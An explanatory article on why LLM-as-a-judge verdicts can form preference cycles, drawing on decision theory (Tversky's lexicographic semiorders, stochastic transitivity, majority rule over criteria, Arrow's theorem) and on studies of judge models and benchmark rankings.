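# When evaluating on several criteria makes a judge's preferences cycle

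## What a preference cycle is and why it matters for an AI judge

A preference cycle is a circular set of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can match these preferences, because each option loses to another. Economists and philosophers have long treated avoiding cycles as a requirement of rational choice. Whether people meet that requirement has been disputed since 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments in which some participants appeared to violate it.

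The dispute now extends to language models used as judges. Developers show a model two answers, ask which is better, and use the verdicts to rank AI systems and train new ones. Some of those verdicts form cycles. One possible explanation, from older research on people, is that a chooser who compares options quality by quality can form cyclic preferences without making a mistake.

### Preference, transitivity and the single score

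A judge strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A above B, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Every cycle breaks transitivity, but if the judge may declare ties, transitivity can also fail without a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the classic example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. No drinker can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but any drinker can taste it between the first and the last. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, therefore count strict cycles separately from violations that involve ties. For a language model, "prefers" means only that the model picks one option when asked, and implies nothing about what goes on inside it.

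One kind of judge cannot cycle. Suppose it holds one fixed number s for each option and always picks the option with the higher number:

- If it picks A over B and B over C, then s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C).
- It follows that s(A) > s(C), so it must pick A over C.

Scoring each option rules out cycles only if the scores are fixed. A judge can cycle if its score for A depends on which option A is compared with, or if its scores fluctuate from one comparison to the next.

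### How a judge model compares answers

Judge models commonly evaluate answers in one of two ways. In pointwise scoring, the model sees one answer at a time and gives it a score. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Recorded pointwise scores cannot form a cycle because numbers are ordered, but pairwise choices can because the model doesn't have to score each answer separately before choosing.

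Evaluators accept that risk because pairwise judging has an advantage in reliability, which Anand (2026) measured in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Under pointwise scoring, judge models disagreed about which systems deserved higher marks, and adding more test questions did not reduce the disagreement. On MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chat models, a single judge's reliability could reach at most 0.60 to 0.80 out of 1, depending on which judges were on the panel. Pairwise judging raised that maximum to 0.986. But it also introduced position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

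Either method can use criteria, the separate qualities that make an answer good, such as correctness or clarity. A written list of criteria is a rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the usual way to get a single score from a rubric, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add the products. Many judges receive a rubric without instructions to add scores this way, so the model must decide how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another.

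A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Three answers to the same question have these scores out of ten:

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 6 | 9 |

X is the most correct answer and the hardest to follow, Z is the least correct and the easiest to follow, and Y is between them on both criteria. With each step down the table, correctness falls by one point and clarity rises by two. No answer beats another on both criteria, so the scores alone do not decide any of the three pairs. The judge needs a rule for trading correctness against clarity, and that rule determines whether its three verdicts form a ranking or a cycle.

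### Why a cycle may be only noise

Suppose a judge has no opinion and flips a coin for each of the three pairs. The three flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Two are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are rankings, so guessing produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

The quarter of triples that guessing makes circular, on average, is also close to the most that any judge can reach over a large set of options. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical formula for the maximum number of circular triples. As the set grows, the maximum share falls towards 25%, and with 30 options it is about 28%. A judge that cycles on 20% of triples is therefore much closer to guessing than the percentage alone suggests.

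A judge with a good ranking will also cycle sometimes if it errs on close calls. The usual model of such errors is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Options of equal strength each win half the time, and the stronger option wins more often as the gap grows. If A beats B in 60% of trials and B beats C in 60%, the model implies that A beats C in 69%, and a single round of the three comparisons is circular 22% of the time. If the two 60% rates rise to 90%, that figure drops to 2%. Brocai and Becker argue that even a sound judge should be expected to be inconsistent between near-equals, whereas a reversal between options far apart is evidence of a real error. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by leading judge models and likewise attributes them mainly to random error.

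Counting cycles is also a crude measure because a single reversed pair can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who ranks 102 objects by the numbers 0 to 101 printed on them, with one pair reversed. The preferences contain one cycle if the reversed pair is 0 and 2, but a hundred if it is 0 and 101.

Repeating each comparison many times helps, but consistency across repetitions is different from freedom from cycles. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented judges. One draws a random ranking at the start of every run and keeps it until the run ends, so it never cycles, but its judgments are worthless. The other gives the same circular answers every time. Telling a real cycle from an accidental one therefore requires working out what pattern of choice rates a transitive judge could produce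 over many trials.

### What choice rates can reveal

P(AB) is the share of trials in which the judge picks A over B. If the judge cannot declare a tie, P(BA) = 1 − P(AB). Researchers test these rates against three conditions.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½.

This is transitivity applied to majority verdicts. It holds for any judge that has one ranking and errs on each pair less than half the time.

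Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more under the same two assumptions:

P(AC) ≥ max(P(AB), P(BC)).

The strong condition reflects the idea that A's lead over C should be at least as large as the larger of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that a judge must satisfy this condition if it holds a score for each option, adds independent noise drawn from the same distribution to each score, and picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model is of this type. A clear failure of the strong condition therefore rules out a single score with noise of this kind, but it does not establish a cycle.

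The third condition comes from a different explanation of why choices vary. In a mixture of orderings, the judge follows a transitive ranking on every occasion, but which ranking it follows changes at random. P(AB) is then the combined probability of all the rankings that place A above B. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to the professor's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, the student finds that the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity fails because P(AC) is only one-third, even though the professor never had a circular preference on any day. The cycle appears only when the student pools the days, just as three voters with transitive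 rankings can produce a circular majority (Condorcet's paradox).

A mixture cannot produce just any rates, however. It must satisfy the triangle inequality

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

for every choice of three options. Since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC), this amounts to saying that the three rates around the circle, P(AB), P(BC) and P(CA), add up to no more than 2. The reason is simple: a ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so an average over rankings cannot exceed two either. The professor's rates sit exactly on the limit. For up to five options, Regenwetter and colleagues note, these inequalities are all that a mixture has to satisfy; larger sets bring further conditions.

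Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, who apply both the weak condition and the mixture model to language models, stress that neither implies the other. A few sets of rates show how the conditions come apart:

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | holds | holds | holds |
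| 60% | 60% | 55% | holds | fails | holds |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | holds, at the limit |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails | fails |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | fails | fails | fails |

No mixture of rankings can produce the row with 90%, 90% and 70%. If the judge ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, it must do both on at least 80%, so it must rank A above C on at least 80%, not 70%. A judge with one fixed ranking could still produce the row by making mistakes on 10% of trials for two of the pairs and 30% for the other. Only the bottom row, which shows the pattern of a stable cycle, cannot be explained in either way.

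Even there, the estimates need enough trials, because rates near one half easily produce a circular majority by chance in a small sample. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that banning ties forces a verdict from a chooser who may have no preference, so a failed test can reflect the missing tie option rather than a circular preference. For judge models, the mixture is a serious alternative to any theory of cycles, and Chawla and colleagues propose it as the explanation for circular choices that a single noisy score cannot fit.

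### What a cycle costs

The most immediate harm from a preference cycle is to rankings. Many evaluations save money by comparing every system with one fixed baseline and ranking the systems by how often they beat it. Suppose a judge firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, although the judge prefers A in a direct comparison. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that rankings on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, do change with the baseline. The problem was limited, as no three systems formed a strict cycle once they averaged over all the instructions and showed each pair in both orders. Comparing every system with every other raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena,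 a leaderboard built on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Cycles are a bigger problem for training. The standard method fits a reward model, which assigns each answer a number, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), who train on verdicts from judges with rubrics, conclude in *Back to Blackwell* that circular preferences leave no best policy to aim for, since every answer loses to some other. That holds only when no answer outside the cycle beats all the others. If a fourth answer D beats A, B and C, D is still the best, though no reward model can reproduce the preferences among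 the other three.

One way to handle a cycle is to drop the reward model and treat training as a game, in which the language model looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If a judge reliably prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues consider this mixing a benefit when the preferences come from people who disagree, because it preserves minority views. The case for mixing is much weaker if the cycle results from how one judge compares criteria.

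The oldest argument against cycles is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. The academic would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, would rather have an associate professorship at $5,500 than that, and would rather have the original offer than the associate post. A dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer. The argument assumes that there is always some sum worth paying for a better option, and an obvious objection is that anyone who foresaw the whole sequence would stop early. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence, in which the academic can pay a small sum at the start to keep the original offer and end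 the trading. Refusing to pay brings an offer of the associate post, and refusing that brings an offer of the assistant post. The academic foresees taking the assistant post at the last step, and therefore taking the associate post at the step before, so pays at the start to avoid that outcome, even though refusing every trade would have kept the professorship for nothing. Similarly, a program that keeps a current best answer and replaces it whenever a judge model picks a challenger could keep returning to the same answers, paying for another comparison at each step.

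## Lexicographic semiorders, which ignore small differences

### A threshold on one criterion

Standard utility theory assumed that indifference is transitive, which requires people to notice every difference in value, however small. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce dropped that assumption. In a semiorder, each option has a value f, and the chooser has a fixed threshold σ. The chooser prefers A to B if f(A) > f(B) + σ, and is indifferent if the two values lie within σ of each other.

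In the earlier example, answers X, Y and Z have correctness scores of 8, 7 and 6. With a threshold σ of 1, a judge that looks only at correctness is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z but prefers X to Z, as with the cups of coffee. Strict preference is still transitive, because if A exceeds B by more than σ and B exceeds C by more than σ, then A exceeds C by more than 2σ. A threshold on a single criterion can therefore never produce a strict cycle. The judge leaves close pairs as ties, and cycles become possible when something else breaks those ties.

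### Adding a second criterion

In a lexicographic semiorder, the next criterion breaks them. The word "lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and look at the second only where the first letters match. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, combined this kind of ordering with Luce's threshold. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, gives the general version, which has a threshold on every criterion:

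1. Put the criteria in a fixed order and set a threshold for each.
2. Compare the two options on the first criterion. If they differ by more than the threshold, choose the better one and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next criterion and do the same.
4. If no criterion separates the options by more than its threshold, declare a tie.

Tversky's own version has no threshold on the last criterion, so any difference on it is enough to settle the choice. In both versions, once a criterion has settled the choice, later criteria have no influence, however large the differences on them.

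The rule can be sensible. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats two candidates within 3 IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

Now suppose a judge compares X, Y and Z on correctness first, ignores differences of 1 or less, and then turns to clarity:

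| Pair | Correctness | Clarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 8 against 7, ignored | 5 against 7 | Y |
| Y and Z | 7 against 6, ignored | 7 against 9 | Z |
| X and Z | 8 against 6, decisive | not consulted | X |

The judge prefers Z to Y, Y to X, and X to Z, which is a cycle. It applied the same rule to all three pairs, without error or randomness. If the judge compares two of the answers and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Tversky noted the same defect in the hiring case, where who gets hired depends on the order of the comparisons.

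A threshold of zero removes the cycle, because any difference in correctness then decides the comparison and the ranking is X, Y, Z. Zero thresholds prevent cycles in any set of options, since the judge consults a later criterion only after an exact tie, and exact ties, unlike near-ties, are transitive. Raising the threshold to 2 also removes this cycle, because clarity then decides every pair and the ranking is Z, Y, X. The cycle occurs only when the threshold is at least 1 and less than 2, so that the judge ignores the difference in correctness between neighbours but not between X and Z.

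The cycle reverses if the judge looks at clarity first and ignores differences of 2 or less. The judge then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. For answers arranged like these, the direction of the cycle indicates which criterion the judge looks at first. Random error gives no reason to expect one direction more than the other.

### Tversky's gambles

Several experiments before 1969 had looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in preferences and found none that were significant. Tversky suspected that the researchers had not chosen their options with a theory in mind. He therefore used the lexicographic semiorder to design five gambles on which it would produce a cycle:

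| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The expected value is the chance of winning multiplied by the payoff, or the average winnings over many plays. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could easily see a difference of 25 cents but had trouble judging a difference of 1/24 of a disc. Tversky predicted that some would ignore this small difference in probability and choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. The difference in probability between a and e is four times as large, so he expected the same people to notice it and choose e.

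He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbours and between a and e. Eight qualified for the main experiment by favouring the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and favouring e over a. This filter was loose enough to pass someone with the consistent ranking b, c, d, e, a, and about 16% of people choosing at random.

The eight returned once a week for five weeks. In each session they saw every pair of the five gambles four times, mixed with an equal number of choices between unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. Each participant made 20 choices per pair, for a total of 200 choices among the five gambles. They could not declare a tie. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

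Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. The first participant, for example, chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five participants at the 5% level, and rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one. The mixture of orderings is harder to exclude. The first participant chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and e over a in 85%. These rates add up to 2.15, above the mixture's limit of 2, but with 20 choices per pair an excess of that size is well within sampling error. Guo reanalysed these data along with later experiments and found little evidence against transitivity.

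In interviews afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly, explaining that they chose the higher payoff between neighbouring options because the difference was small, but the higher probability between a and e because the difference was big. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

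Tversky also tested whether the spacing of the gambles mattered. He gave 36 other undergraduates the original set and two variations, and counted how many met the screening criterion on each. Thirteen met it on the original set, but six did when he doubled the steps in probability. The theory predicts this drop, since larger steps are harder to overlook. Eight met it when he kept the probabilities but lowered the payoffs and cut the steps between them from 25 cents to 10. Random choice alone would produce between five and six, and only the original set produced clearly more than that.

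The drop from thirteen to eight is hard to explain with the simplest version of the rule, in which any difference in payoff decides the choice between neighbouring options. Some participants may have had a threshold for payoffs too, or weighed payoff against probability, as Tversky's more general additive difference rule allows. With 36 people, the drop could also be partly due to chance.

### Tversky's college applicants

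The second experiment replaced gambles with hypothetical college applicants, each described by a bar chart of percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. In the first set of ten applicants, intellectual ability rose from 63 to 90 in steps of 3, while emotional stability fell in steps of 6 and social facility in steps of 10. Thirty-six undergraduates each made one choice for each of the 45 pairs.

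Fifteen students qualified for the second stage by choosing the applicant with lower intellectual ability in at least six of the nine choices between neighbours, and the one with higher ability in at least seven of the ten choices between applicants far apart. Tversky estimated each student's threshold from these choices. One student's estimate was 9 percentile points. He sorted the fifteen into four groups and built five new profiles for each group, spaced so that the difference between neighbours was below the threshold and the difference between the extremes was above it. About two weeks later, the students chose three times between each pair of new profiles, so each made 30 critical choices.

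The students picked the less able of two neighbouring applicants about 78% of the time, but the more able of the two extreme applicants in 43 of 45 choices. Of all the sets of three profiles, 30.7% were circular. Tversky estimated that this share would have been 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under the lexicographic semiorder. For 14 of the 15 students, the share was higher than the estimate under weak stochastic transitivity. But each student made only three choices per pair, so there is little data on any one student.

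None of the students had noticed the cycles. A few firmly denied them and asked to see the record. After seeing it, one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Once Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder, though, that student considered it a reasonable way to choose.

The students' rule came partly from the instructions, in which Tversky told them that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other qualities had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. This gave them an order of criteria and a reason to ignore small gaps on the first. A rubric that ranks its criteria gives a judge model much the same guidance, except that it may not specify how small a gap to ignore.

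Because Tversky screened the participants, neither experiment shows how common cycles are. He said explicitly that he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and he argued that selecting participants in advance does not affect whether a given person's choices violate transitivity. That is correct for each individual here, because the later choices were a fresh test.

Tversky did not conclude that the participants were irrational. Weighing every criterion takes effort, and a shortcut that ignores small differences may usually come close to what a person would choose after full consideration. He had designed the options specifically to exploit the shortcut. But it can also lead to poor choices outside the laboratory when many small differences add up. Tversky describes a buyer who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089 and accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and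 other extras one at a time because each adds little to the price. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic model than pay $504 more.

### The priority heuristic

Tversky had to estimate thresholds or select people whose thresholds suited his gambles. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a version for choices between gambles that fixes both the order of the criteria and the thresholds in advance. For gambles with two outcomes and no losses, it works as follows:

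1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of getting the minimum gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The first threshold depends on the pair, which sets the heuristic apart from a standard lexicographic semiorder. Suppose the options are $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $200. The minimum gains are $100 and $0, and the threshold is $20, so the heuristic favours the certain $100. If the prize is $2,000 instead, the threshold rises to $200. The difference in minimum gains no longer counts, and the heuristic favours the gamble because it has the lower probability of its minimum. (The full version also rounds the threshold to a convenient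 number such as 10, 20 or 50.)

All of Tversky's gambles have a minimum gain of zero, so the heuristic never chooses between them at the first step. The probabilities of winning nothing differ by about 4 percentage points between neighbours and 8 between gambles two steps apart. Both differences are below the threshold, so the heuristic chooses the gamble with the higher payoff. At three steps the difference is 12.5 points, which exceeds the threshold, so it chooses the gamble with the lower probability of winning nothing. The heuristic therefore predicts a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. Brandstätter and colleagues compared it with Tversky's data averaged over participants and found that it matched the majority choice in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was a against d, where choices split 51% to 49%.

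The thresholds were not adjusted to fit these choices, so the match is more informative than it would be for a model with free parameters. But the averages come from eight people Tversky had selected for showing this pattern. Averaging can also create a cycle that no individual has, as in Condorcet's paradox.

The heuristic did well on choices unrelated to cycles. It predicted the majority choice in all 14 of a well-known set of problems by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, and in 87% of 90 problems with five-outcome gambles. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading model in which people weigh outcomes by transformed probabilities, averaged 64% and 73% on the same two sets, with parameters taken from other data. Brandstätter and colleagues restrict the heuristic to difficult choices, excluding pairs in which one gamble is better in every respect or has a much higher expected value. The heuristic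 also requires outcomes and probabilities, so it cannot be applied directly to essays or chatbot answers. The idea of fixing the order and the thresholds before looking at the choices does carry over.

### What Manzini and Mariotti's axioms add

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, proved that some lexicographic semiorder can reproduce any set of strict pairwise choices if the researcher can invent the criteria. The construction gives every option its own criterion. On A's criterion, A counts as good, every option that loses to A counts as bad, and the rest are neutral. Only the gap between good and bad exceeds the threshold. When A beats B, A's criterion settles the choice in A's favour, and no other criterion separates the two. So a cycle in pairwise choices is never, by itself, evidence for the rule. The researcher must also specify the judge's criteria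 in advance and show that cycles appear where those criteria predict them.

Choices from three or more options can also test whether a judge follows the rule. Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets by elimination. At each step, the chooser drops every option that scores below another remaining option by more than the threshold on the current criterion. Applied to X, Y and Z, with correctness first and a threshold of 1, this eliminates Z, whose correctness score of 6 is 2 below X's 8. Y then beats X on clarity, 7 to 5. A judge following the rule would therefore choose Y from all three answers, even though it prefers Z to Y when it sees only those two.

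An earlier paper by the same economists, Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, asks what choices are possible when someone draws up a shortlist by one criterion and selects from it by another. The criteria here need not have thresholds; each is just a list of which options beat which. They proved that a pattern of choices fits this description if and only if it satisfies two conditions, or axioms:

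- **Expansion.** An option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined.
- **Weak WARP.** If someone chooses steak over fish when only those two are on the menu, and also chooses steak from a long menu that includes fish, they do not choose fish from a shorter menu that still includes steak. (WARP is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids any such reversal between menus.)

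Both axioms permit cycles. One example is a commuter who chooses among three routes to work, first by traffic and then by length. Route B has less traffic than C, but the commuter cannot compare the traffic on A with that on B or C. C is the shortest route and B the longest. The commuter therefore takes B over C because it has less traffic, but A over B and C over A because they are shorter. When all three routes are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

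Under Expansion, an option that wins both of its pairwise comparisons cannot lose when all three options are available. Lexicographic semiorders satisfy this condition with any number of criteria, because an option that no other can eliminate in a pair cannot be eliminated from the full set. If a judge model reliably preferred B to A and B to C but chose A from all three, and the order of the answers in the prompt was not responsible, none of these rules could explain its choices.

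For lexicographic semiorders, the 2012 paper replaces these axioms with a single condition, Reducibility. For any collection of menus, there must be two options, x and y, such that removing y from a menu containing x never changes the choice, as long as the reduced menu is also in the collection. If the set of options is finite and choices are observed from every possible menu, this condition holds exactly when some lexicographic semiorder fits the choices. Observing every menu requires a lot of data, since ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more.

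In an earlier draft of *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) compare the rule with an ordered checklist of yes/no properties, in which each item eliminates the options that lack the property. On certain domains, choosing by such a checklist is equivalent to maximising a utility function. If the checklist is finite, one such function is the binary number formed by writing an option's answers in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In any comparison, the option with the higher number wins, and because each option's number is fixed, the checklist cannot produce a cycle.

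A third, neutral value changes this, if the judge treats neutral as too close to both good and bad to separate them. The 2012 paper gives an example with three criteria, consulted from left to right:

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | neutral | good | bad |
| y | good | bad | good |
| z | bad | neutral | good |

The first criterion distinguishes only y from z, and favours y. The second favours x over y. Neither distinguishes x from z, so the third decides that pair, in favour of z. The judge therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle. If the judge instead treated neutral as a separate grade between bad and good, the first criterion alone would rank all three options.

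## Majority rule across criteria and adding up differences

A lexicographic semiorder can cycle because it ignores some criteria in some comparisons. A judge that uses every criterion in every comparison can also cycle, whether it counts the criteria each option wins or adds up the differences.

### Counting wins

Majority rule over criteria prefers the option that scores higher on more criteria, whatever the margins. Take three options with these scores:

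| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Q beats P on the second and third criteria, P beats R on the first and second, and R beats Q on the first and third. A judge using majority rule therefore prefers Q to P, P to R, and R to Q. In every pair, the winner leads by one point on two criteria and trails by two points on the other. Each option's scores total 6, so a judge that added them would rate all three equally.

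Majority rule cannot produce a strict cycle with only two criteria. One option beats another if it is better on one criterion and at least as good on the other, and this relation is transitive. Majority rule does not pick a winner between any two of the earlier answers X, Y and Z, since in each pair one answer is more correct and the other is clearer.

Requiring a bigger majority makes cycles longer but does not prevent them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine someone comparing options on twelve equally important criteria, knowing only which option ranks higher on each. Twelve options can form a cycle in which each option beats the next on eleven of the twelve criteria. Number the options and let the first criterion rank them in order from 1 to 12. The second criterion starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 2 last,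 and so on. Each option then ranks above the next, with 12 followed by 1, on every criterion except the one that puts the next option first. A cycle with eleven-to-one leads cannot be shorter than this. No ranking can agree with every step of a cycle, so each of the twelve criteria must reverse at least one step, and each step can be reversed by only one criterion.

### Criteria as voters

The cycle among P, Q and R is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The first criterion ranks the options P, R, Q; the second, Q, P, R; and the third, R, Q, P. The professor who met a student in three different places also had three rotated rankings, but followed only one each day. A judge using majority rule consults all three rankings in every comparison and, without error, reaches the same cycle every time. It always prefers P to R, R to Q and Q to P, so the rates of these three preferences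 add up to 3. For a mixture of orderings, the sum cannot exceed 2.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority rule. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, with ties allowed. Applied to criteria, it shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
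- If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Majority rule meets all four conditions but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. A lexicographic rule with zero thresholds always produces one, but any difference on the first criterion outweighs all differences on the others.

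A weighted sum of scores never cycles, so the theorem does not show that every sensible way of combining criteria must cycle. The weighted sum violates the third condition, because the overall order of A and B can change when the margins change, even if no criterion reverses its order. This is hardly a defect when the judge's scores are meaningful.

The theorem also does not imply that a particular set of criteria will produce a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorem does not apply directly to a typical AI benchmark, because the benchmark's metrics do not generate every possible combination of rankings. They look for structure in the rankings that prevents majority cycles. One such structure is single-peakedness, which means the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and ranks the options on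 each side of it lower the further away they are. With an odd number of criteria and no ties within a criterion, majority rule then always gives a ranking. For three options, single-peakedness means that at least one of them is not last on any criterion. P, Q and R fail this test because each is last on one criterion.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people seldom call majority rule irrational when a group uses it, even though it can produce cycles. A single judge has less excuse for using it, because voters have a claim to equal treatment that criteria lack. A judge who can see that one answer is slightly clearer but badly wrong has little reason to count those differences equally. Majority rule makes more sense when the judge has only rankings, or when the scores come in units that nobody knows how to trade off.

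### May's marriage partners

An early experiment on majority rule over criteria concerned the choice of a spouse. Kenneth May presented 62 college students with three hypothetical candidates:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. All seventeen students who had circular preferences preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, as majority rule predicts.

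Seventeen of the 62 students had cyclic preferences. That is 27%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, so the number of cycles proves little. Their direction is much more informative, because if both directions were equally likely, the chance of all seventeen following the prediction would be 1 in 131,072. May took this as evidence that these students were using majority rule.

Students could also have produced this result by picking one of the three criteria at random for each pair and choosing on that criterion alone. Such a student would agree with majority rule two-thirds of the time on each pair, and would produce the predicted cycle in 30% of cases and its reverse in 4%. Given seventeen cycles, all of them would run in the predicted direction about 13% of the time. Repeating the choices would distinguish the explanations, since a student using majority rule would give the same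 answers each time.

Forty-five of the 62 students did not cycle, and 21 of those 45 ranked the candidates by intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment as informal and conclude that the students found majority rule less than compelling. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew a much broader conclusion, that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. Cycles from 17 students choosing imaginary spouses are too little evidence for that conclusion. Tversky listed May's study among those that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

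In a later experiment, participants chose repeatedly between potential partners for both short-term and long-term relationships. According to *Transitive Mate Preferences*, four transitive models all explained the choices better overall than four models that allow cycles.

### Metrics that vote on models

Gordienko and colleagues applied majority rule to published benchmark results. Their main data come from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several metrics for each language model, and cover 23 models of the GPT-4 generation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models had these results:

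| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The cycle comes entirely from counting which model did better on each metric, without a judge model comparing them.

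The researchers searched every subject for such cycles, using all sets of three metrics from a list of six, and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. To keep trivial gaps from creating cycles, they counted a metric only if the two models' scores differed by more than a small tolerance. They also recorded the smallest gap behind any metric win in each cycle. For the six wins in the example above, it is 0.08, the difference in time between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This measure is rough because it compares seconds with bytes and shares of correct answers.

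A tolerance also changes the rule. If a judge ignores differences of 1 or less among P, Q and R, only the two-point differences count. P then beats Q on the first criterion, Q beats R on the second, and R beats P on the third. The judge's preferences still cycle, but in the opposite direction.

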